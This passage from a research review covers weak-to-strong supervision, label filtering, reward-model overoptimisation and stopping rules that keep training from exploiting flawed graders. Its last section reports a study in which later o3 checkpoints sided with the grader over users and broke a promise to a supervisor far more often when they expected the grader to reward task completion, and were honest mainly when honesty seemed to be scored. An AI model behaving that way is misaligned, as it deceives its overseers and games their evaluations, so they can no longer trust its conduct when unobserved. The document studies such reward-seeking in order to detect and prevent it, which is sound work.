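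Because the trusted labels are correct, structured errors can mislead the overseer only if the sample doesn't represent the task. Even a random sample can miss rare kinds of question, and Li and Cai include this problem in their analysis of how many clean labels an overseer needs. If the supervisor is always wrong on a kind of question that makes up 1% of the task, a random sample of 100 labels has a 37% chance of missing those questions entirely. With 460 labels, the chance is about 1%.

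### Ordinary regularisation did not help

If the overseer cannot find the best moment to stop, it would help to have a student whose accuracy does not fall. But weight decay (which pushes the student's weights toward zero), dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network) and low-rank updates (which limit how each layer's weights can change) all failed to help in OpenAI's preliminary trials in 2023. The researchers also tried three other methods:

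- Weight averaging, which uses a running average of the student's weights over the course of training.
- Training a linear classifier on the student's features before fine-tuning the whole network.
- A loss function designed to tolerate wrong labels.

None of these improved on ordinary fine-tuning either. The researchers note that their students were already bad at imitating the weak labels, and that regularisation could matter more for students that imitate them well.

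These methods probably failed because they limit how the student fits all labels, right or wrong. The confidence loss worked better on the language tasks because it reduces the influence of a weak label when the student's prediction differs from it. Filtering goes further by removing doubtful labels before training starts.

In 2023, researchers tried a simple filter that kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

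### Filtering by consistency

Shi and colleagues had more success on mathematics problems with a filter based on repeated answers. They sample ten answers to each question from the weaker model and use the most common one as the label. If eight of the ten agree, the confidence is 80%. The student first trains only on questions whose confidence is above a threshold. It then answers each discarded question several times. A fresh copy of the strong model trains on the student's consistent answers together with the labeled questions from the first stage.

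The second stage exists because strict filtering removes hard questions. As the threshold rose, the average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share of questions on counting and probability fell from 10.79% to 4.31%.

The next table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 70B on grade-school problems. Without filtering, it was 75.20%.

| Threshold in first stage | After first stage | After second stage, consistent answers added | After second stage, all answers added |
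|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78.99% | 80.89% | 78.31% |
| 60% | 80.07% | 81.50% | 78.84% |
| 70% | 80.28% | 81.19% | 80.28% |
| 80% | 80.06% | 80.74% | 79.59% |

The filtering itself uses no true labels, but an overseer could not have known that a threshold of 60% was best. That matters little here, since even the worst threshold gave 80.74% after both stages, 5.5 points above unfiltered training. The choice of threshold may matter more elsewhere, since in a third round with DeepSeek models, the best threshold was 100% on grade-school problems and 30% on the harder MATH problems.

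Without a comparison of stopping rules, the results show that cleaner labels produce better students, but not that they reduce the stopping gap.

Consistent answers can also be wrong. Suppose a supervisor answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. Of its 300 wrong answers, 200 vary from sample to sample and 100 are the same every time. If the filter keeps 600 of the correct answers and only the 100 consistent wrong ones, label accuracy rises from 70% to 86%. But the remaining errors are all consistent, and those may be the easiest for a student to learn. The student could then repeat them on the discarded questions in the second stage, where a filter based on the student's own consistency would keep them.

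### Learning which labels to trust

The trust functions of Uzunoğlu and colleagues are meant to detect wrong answers even when the supervisor gives them confidently. A trust function is a small neural network that takes the supervisor's internal activations at the last word or symbol of its answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. It is trained on questions with true labels. The overseer then applies it to the new task and trains the student on the highest-scoring weak labels.

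For multiple-choice questions, the trust function was trained on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and used to filter labels on five other benchmarks. About 98% of the Qwen3 0.6B labels it selected were correct. For mathematics, it was trained on MATH and used to filter answers to harder competition problems. For chess, its true labels came from the same collection of puzzles as the task. Each row of the next table compares students trained on the same number of examples.

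| Task | Supervisor and student | Unfiltered weak labels | Trusted weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Qwen3 0.6B, 14B | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Multiple choice | OLMo2 1B, 13B | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess | Qwen3 0.6B, 14B | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess | OLMo2 1B, 13B | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

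On multiple choice, trusted labels did as well as true labels or better in six of eight pairs of models, judged by statistical tests. The chess results were more mixed. The largest Qwen student did better with trusted labels than true ones, mostly because of the puzzles the filter selected. When the researchers kept the same puzzles but used the official best moves as labels, accuracy hardly changed, at 43.6%. The OLMo2 student stayed 13 points behind the version trained on true labels.

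The filter favours easy puzzles, but this does not explain the gains for large students. The largest Qwen student scored only 35.9% with randomly chosen puzzles of the same difficulty.

The method can also work in steps, with each student supervising a larger one. On chess, such a chain brought the 14-billion-parameter model to 48.2%, compared with 44.1% in a single step. The chain used the large supply of labelled puzzles to train a new trust function along the way.

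In a separate chess test, the researchers varied the number of true labels used to train the trust function and measured how often it scored a correct answer above a wrong one. It did so 76% of the time with 100 labels, 84% with 1,000, 89% with 10,000 and 96% with 50,000. A few hundred labels may therefore give a useful filter, but not the accuracy behind the main results.

An overseer can use further true labels from the new task to decide how strict the filter should be. Among $n$ labelled examples above a chosen trust score, let $\hat r$ be the share that the supervisor got wrong. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true share is at most

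$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

To be 95% sure that no more than 10% of the selected labels are wrong, the overseer needs at least 150 labelled examples above the threshold, even if all 150 are correct. In one test, the chosen threshold kept 16% of the examples, so the overseer would have to label about 930 random examples to get 150 above it. Trying several thresholds on the same examples weakens the guarantee.

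Trust functions worked less well when the format of the task changed, such as from multiple choice to chess. Structured errors could cause a similar failure within one format. If the supervisor has a misconception that never came up on the related task, the trust function can't have learned to recognize it. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave human labels to future work, and their current method could not read a person's internal activations.

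### Weighting several supervisors

If an overseer has several weak supervisors, a less accurate one can produce a better student, because the student filters out some errors and inherits others. In simulations by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were unstructured and 0.34 when they were structured.

An overseer cannot settle the choice using unlabelled data. Li and Cai give an example of two situations that an overseer cannot tell apart. The best weights for the two supervisors are 5/8 and 3/8 in the first situation, and 3/8 and 5/8 in the second.

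Their solution is to train one student on each supervisor's labels and use a random sample of true labels to decide how much weight each should get. For a student that is linear in its labels, combining the students in this way is the same as training one student on a weighted mixture of the labels. With $m$ supervisors and $n$ true labels, the expected squared error exceeds that of the best weighting by at most

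$$\frac{v^2(m-1)}{n},$$

where $v^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared label for any question. If the labels are +1 and −1, then $v^2 = 1$. With five supervisors and 400 true labels, the expected loss is at most 0.01, on a scale where always answering 0 has an error of 1. The bound does not depend on the size of the student.

The overseer can also use true labels to test whether a student will beat its supervisor. In simulations with a 10% limit on the chance of any wrong verdict, this took 100 to 110 labels when all the comparisons depended on the same missing information. When the comparisons were independent, it took from 175 labels for two comparisons to 749 labels for 256 comparisons.

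All of these experiments used synthetic data, and the theory does not cover ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model. The theory also requires a stopping time that does not depend on the labels, such as a training length fixed in advance, so it does not apply to weak-label stopping.

Weighting the supervisors cannot remove an error that they all share. If five essay graders each give length a weight of 0.5, any weighted average of their scores also gives length a weight of 0.5, and a student that trains on that average for long enough will learn to reward length.

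## Does the same problem arise in reinforcement learning from a learned reward?

The same problem arises when a language model trains to score well with a reward model. Its score can keep rising while the true quality of its responses peaks and then falls. As in weak-to-strong training, finding the peak takes some measure of true quality. One stopping rule provably avoids the decline without such a measure, but it needs a limit on how wrong the reward model can be, and it often stops too soon.

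In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict which responses people prefer, and a language model then trains to write responses the reward model scores highly. Burns and colleagues trained reward models but did not train a language model on their scores, so the evidence comes from other experiments.

### The gold-reward experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurement of the decline. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the truth:

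1. The large "gold" reward model scores pairs of responses, and the higher score in each pair decides which response counts as better.
2. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, train on up to 90,000 of these comparisons.
3. A language model trains to raise its proxy score.
4. The researchers track its gold score along the way.

As in weak-to-strong training, the experimenter knows the truth, but training does not use it directly. Here, however, the comparisons are all correct by definition, so the proxy's errors come from its limited size and data rather than from a weak supervisor.

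The amount of optimisation is measured by the KL divergence, which says how far the model's distribution of responses has moved from that of the starting model. Let $d$ be its square root. With the starting model's gold score set to zero, the gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$ and almost the same $a$, so the language model could train for longer before its gold score fell.

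This pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train a language model directly on preference comparisons, with quality judged by GPT-4.

### The best stopping point

The gold score peaks where its derivative is zero:

$$a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{a}{b}-1\right).$$

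At that point the gold score is $b\,d^*$. If training instead stops at $c$ times the best distance, the formula gives

$$\frac{R(c\,d^*)}{R(d^*)} = c\,(1-\log c),$$

whatever the values of $a$ and $b$.

| Distance from the starting model, relative to the best | Share of the best possible gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 89% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 2.7 | 0% |
| 3 | −30% |

Stopping at half the best distance therefore costs much less than going twice as far. Without a penalty on KL divergence, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so the same holds approximately for training time. (The formula is unreliable very close to the starting model, where it has an infinite slope.)

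An overseer cannot calculate $d^*$ from the proxy score, because fitting $a$ and $b$ requires gold scores. But a rough estimate might be enough. If the true ratio $a/b$ is 3 and the overseer underestimates $b$ by 10%, training goes about 40% past $d^*$ but keeps 93% of the maximum gain. The overseer could try to estimate the constants on a similar task where quality is measurable, but this carries the same risk as borrowing a training length from another task.

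Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep the model close to its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, so choosing its size posed the same problem as choosing when to stop. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

A related theorem covers best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) proves that as $n$ grows, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once, so an overseer who finds a peak doesn't have to look for another. But the paper's algorithm for finding the peak requires true rewards as input.

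### Where the parallel with fixed labels breaks

In weak-to-strong training, the questions and weak labels are fixed before the student starts training. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on responses it writes itself, so training can steer it toward responses that the reward model scores too highly, even if it rarely wrote them at first. The model can end up worse than it was before training.

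An invented example shows how few errors this takes. Suppose the quality of responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model ranks 99% of them perfectly. The other 1% are worthless, but the reward model gives them its top score. Shown two random responses, it picks the better one about 98% of the time. Under best-of-$n$ sampling, the results are:

| Responses sampled | Chance of choosing a worthless one | Average quality of the chosen response |
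|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.00 |

The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons between the starting model's responses would be 98% throughout, so measuring it would not reveal the collapse. For this reason, *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the reward model's accuracy among the best responses matters, not its average accuracy.

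Random errors are much less harmful, as they were with fixed labels. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a higher proxy score always raises the expected gold score, though by less than the proxy score rises. They attribute the decline in gold score mainly to responses that differ from those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout that data but stop being better at lengths it does not cover.

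Fresh labels on the model's current responses could reduce this problem. Suppose the overseer retrains the reward model in $k$ rounds, each covering an equal part of the distance. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and the distances add up, Gao and colleagues' formula becomes

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k).$$

Both the best distance and the gain at that distance are then $k$ times as large. The researchers did not test this and expect it to fail once the rounds are short enough.

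With a weak supervisor, by contrast, more labels make it easier for the student to learn the supervisor's errors. Fresh labels help in the formula because they come from the gold model, which is always correct. If the labels come from people who consistently misjudge some responses, retraining can correct the reward model's mistakes about what people choose, but not the mistakes in those choices. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out people's own mistakes.

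The effect of model size also differs. In weak-to-strong training, larger students lost more accuracy after their peak. Gao and colleagues found that language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence and had a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. Because they compared only two sizes, this is weak evidence of a general rule.

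### A stopping rule with a guarantee

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a stopping rule that doesn't use the true reward. They study small decision problems, such as finding a route across a grid, in which a reward function gives a number to each action in each state and can therefore be written as a vector. A second vector, $\eta$, records how often the trained agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The agent's expected reward $J$ is the dot product of the two vectors.

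The angle between the true and proxy reward vectors measures how far the proxy departs from the truth, once the parts that cannot affect the ranking of behaviours have been removed. At an angle of zero, both rewards rank all behaviours identically. The overseer has to supply an upper limit $\theta$ on this angle. Training then stops at the first step $i$ where

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(i+1)-J_{\text{proxy}}(i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert} < \sin\theta \,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}}\rVert.$$

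The left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in behaviour. It is largest when behaviour moves straight along the proxy vector. As the agent reaches the limits of what its environment allows, it has to move at an angle $\varphi$ to that vector, which multiplies the gain by $\cos\varphi$. The rule stops training when $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$, or equivalently when $\varphi + \theta > 90^\circ$. Beyond that point, the true reward could lie more than 90 degrees from the direction of movement, so the next step could lower it. With $\theta = 30^\circ$, training stops once the gain per unit of change drops below half its maximum.

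If the true angle is no larger than $\theta$, the true reward cannot fall before training stops. If the gain per unit of change also keeps shrinking throughout training, the chosen checkpoint has the highest worst-case true reward of any checkpoint in the run.

Without the rule, the true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every such decline, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. It loses reward because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle might fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. The loss was smaller when $\theta$ was small.

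Setting $\theta$ too low removes the guarantee, and in the worst case the decline is as large as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from how the reward was learned or from expert judgements of the true reward. The second option again requires some true evaluations. Applying the rule to a language model would also be difficult, because $\eta$ has an entry for every possible action in every state, and estimating it from sampled runs can take a lot of compute and give noisy results.

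### A limit based on the amount of preference data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, link the amount of useful optimisation to something the overseer does know, the number of comparisons $M$ behind the reward model. In a simplified model with normally distributed true rewards, they prove that

$$\text{gain in true reward} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

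Here $K$ is the KL divergence, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(pM)$, further optimisation cannot raise the limit, so they recommend letting $K$ grow in line with $\log(pM)$. This growth is slow, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\log M$ only from 6.4 to 12.6.

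They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best gold score under best-of-$n$ sampling grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$ almost exactly as predicted, and the pattern held when noise changed a third of the labels. But they used the gold scores to find the best $n$ for each proxy, so the experiment supports the predicted size of the peak but doesn't show that an overseer could find the peak from $M$ alone. The overseer would also have to guess $p$. They did not test training a language model on the reward.

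### Stopping on a separate evaluation

If a better judge exists but is too expensive to score every response, the overseer can use it on occasional checkpoints. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to satisfy rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. GPT-4o mini decided which criteria each answer met. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded answers to a separate set of questions.

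On medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The researchers also tried dropping a random part of each rubric at every step so that the model could not rely on any single criterion. The table gives the stronger judge's scores.

| Questions | Model size | Best checkpoint, ordinary training | Average over steps 400–600, ordinary training | Average over steps 400–600, about half of criteria dropped |
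|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 8B | 31.2% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Medical | 4B | 27.9% | 23.2% | 26.2% |
| Medical | 1.7B | 19.8% | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| Science | 8B | 67.5% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Science | 4B | 63.2% | 41.6% | 43.7% |
| Science | 1.7B | 50.3% | 34.4% | 37.8% |

In all six cases, the best checkpoint of ordinary training beat the late average with dropout. Each best score is the highest of about 30, so it is slightly inflated, but this cannot plausibly explain differences of 10 points or more on the science questions. When training stopped mattered more here than whether it used dropout, while Burns and colleagues found the reverse for the confidence loss on language tasks.

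An overseer could use this rule in practice if the stronger judge can assess the task. That judge is still a model and makes its own errors. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the stronger judge could not make its scores fall while the training judge's scores rise, but errors that change as the trained model changes could.

The overseer also has to decide how much of a decline justifies stopping. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) stops training after two consecutive falls in a held-out score and keeps the best checkpoint. In simulations that mixed runs with and without a decline, this rule caught 99% of the declining runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the others. A fixed stop halfway through training wrongly ended about 65% of the runs without a decline, and waiting for the training loss to level off caught only 38% of the declining runs. Every declining run was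 simulated with a single peak, so real training may be harder to judge.

Choosing a checkpoint with a small evaluation set can be unreliable. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a checkpoint that scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions but 55.6% in a 500-question evaluation. The apparent advantages used to choose between checkpoints also disappeared in the larger evaluation. The paper recommends using at least 500 questions to choose a checkpoint.

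Two other methods avoid a separate evaluation. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) chooses a checkpoint by averaging the logged training rewards on the examples where the model is least certain, and reports results at least as good as those from a validation set. A consistent error in the training reward would probably distort this choice. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stops training when a detector finds signs that the model is exploiting the reward. GPT-4 judged this better than a KL penalty in a test with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. None of these studies seems to have used human ratings to decide when to stop.

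### Later o3 checkpoints sided more with the grader

A separate evaluation works only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is grading it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, suggests that longer training can undermine this consistency. The evidence comes from four checkpoints of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. A grader in this study is any automated process that scores a model's outputs, such as a code test or a learned reward model.

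For each checkpoint, they trained copies on invented documents describing what different parties want. For example, one copy's documents say that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, while the other copy's documents say the reverse. If each copy writes code in the style its documents say the grader prefers, the checkpoint tends to follow the grader over users. Across 14 coding evaluations, this tendency grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. There was little change in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

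Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its task only by using that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The study does not track a peak in true quality, so it does not show when to stop training. The evidence also comes from a single training run, and the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main coding evaluations. Højmark and colleagues checked several other explanations, such as later checkpoints being better at absorbing the documents, and found that none accounted for the results.

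When the model believed that the grader rewards honesty, the late checkpoint broke fewer promises than the early one. An overseer could therefore prefer the late checkpoint if the model recognised that the overseer's honesty test was graded, even though the late checkpoint's honesty depended far more than the early one's on what it expected to be rewarded.
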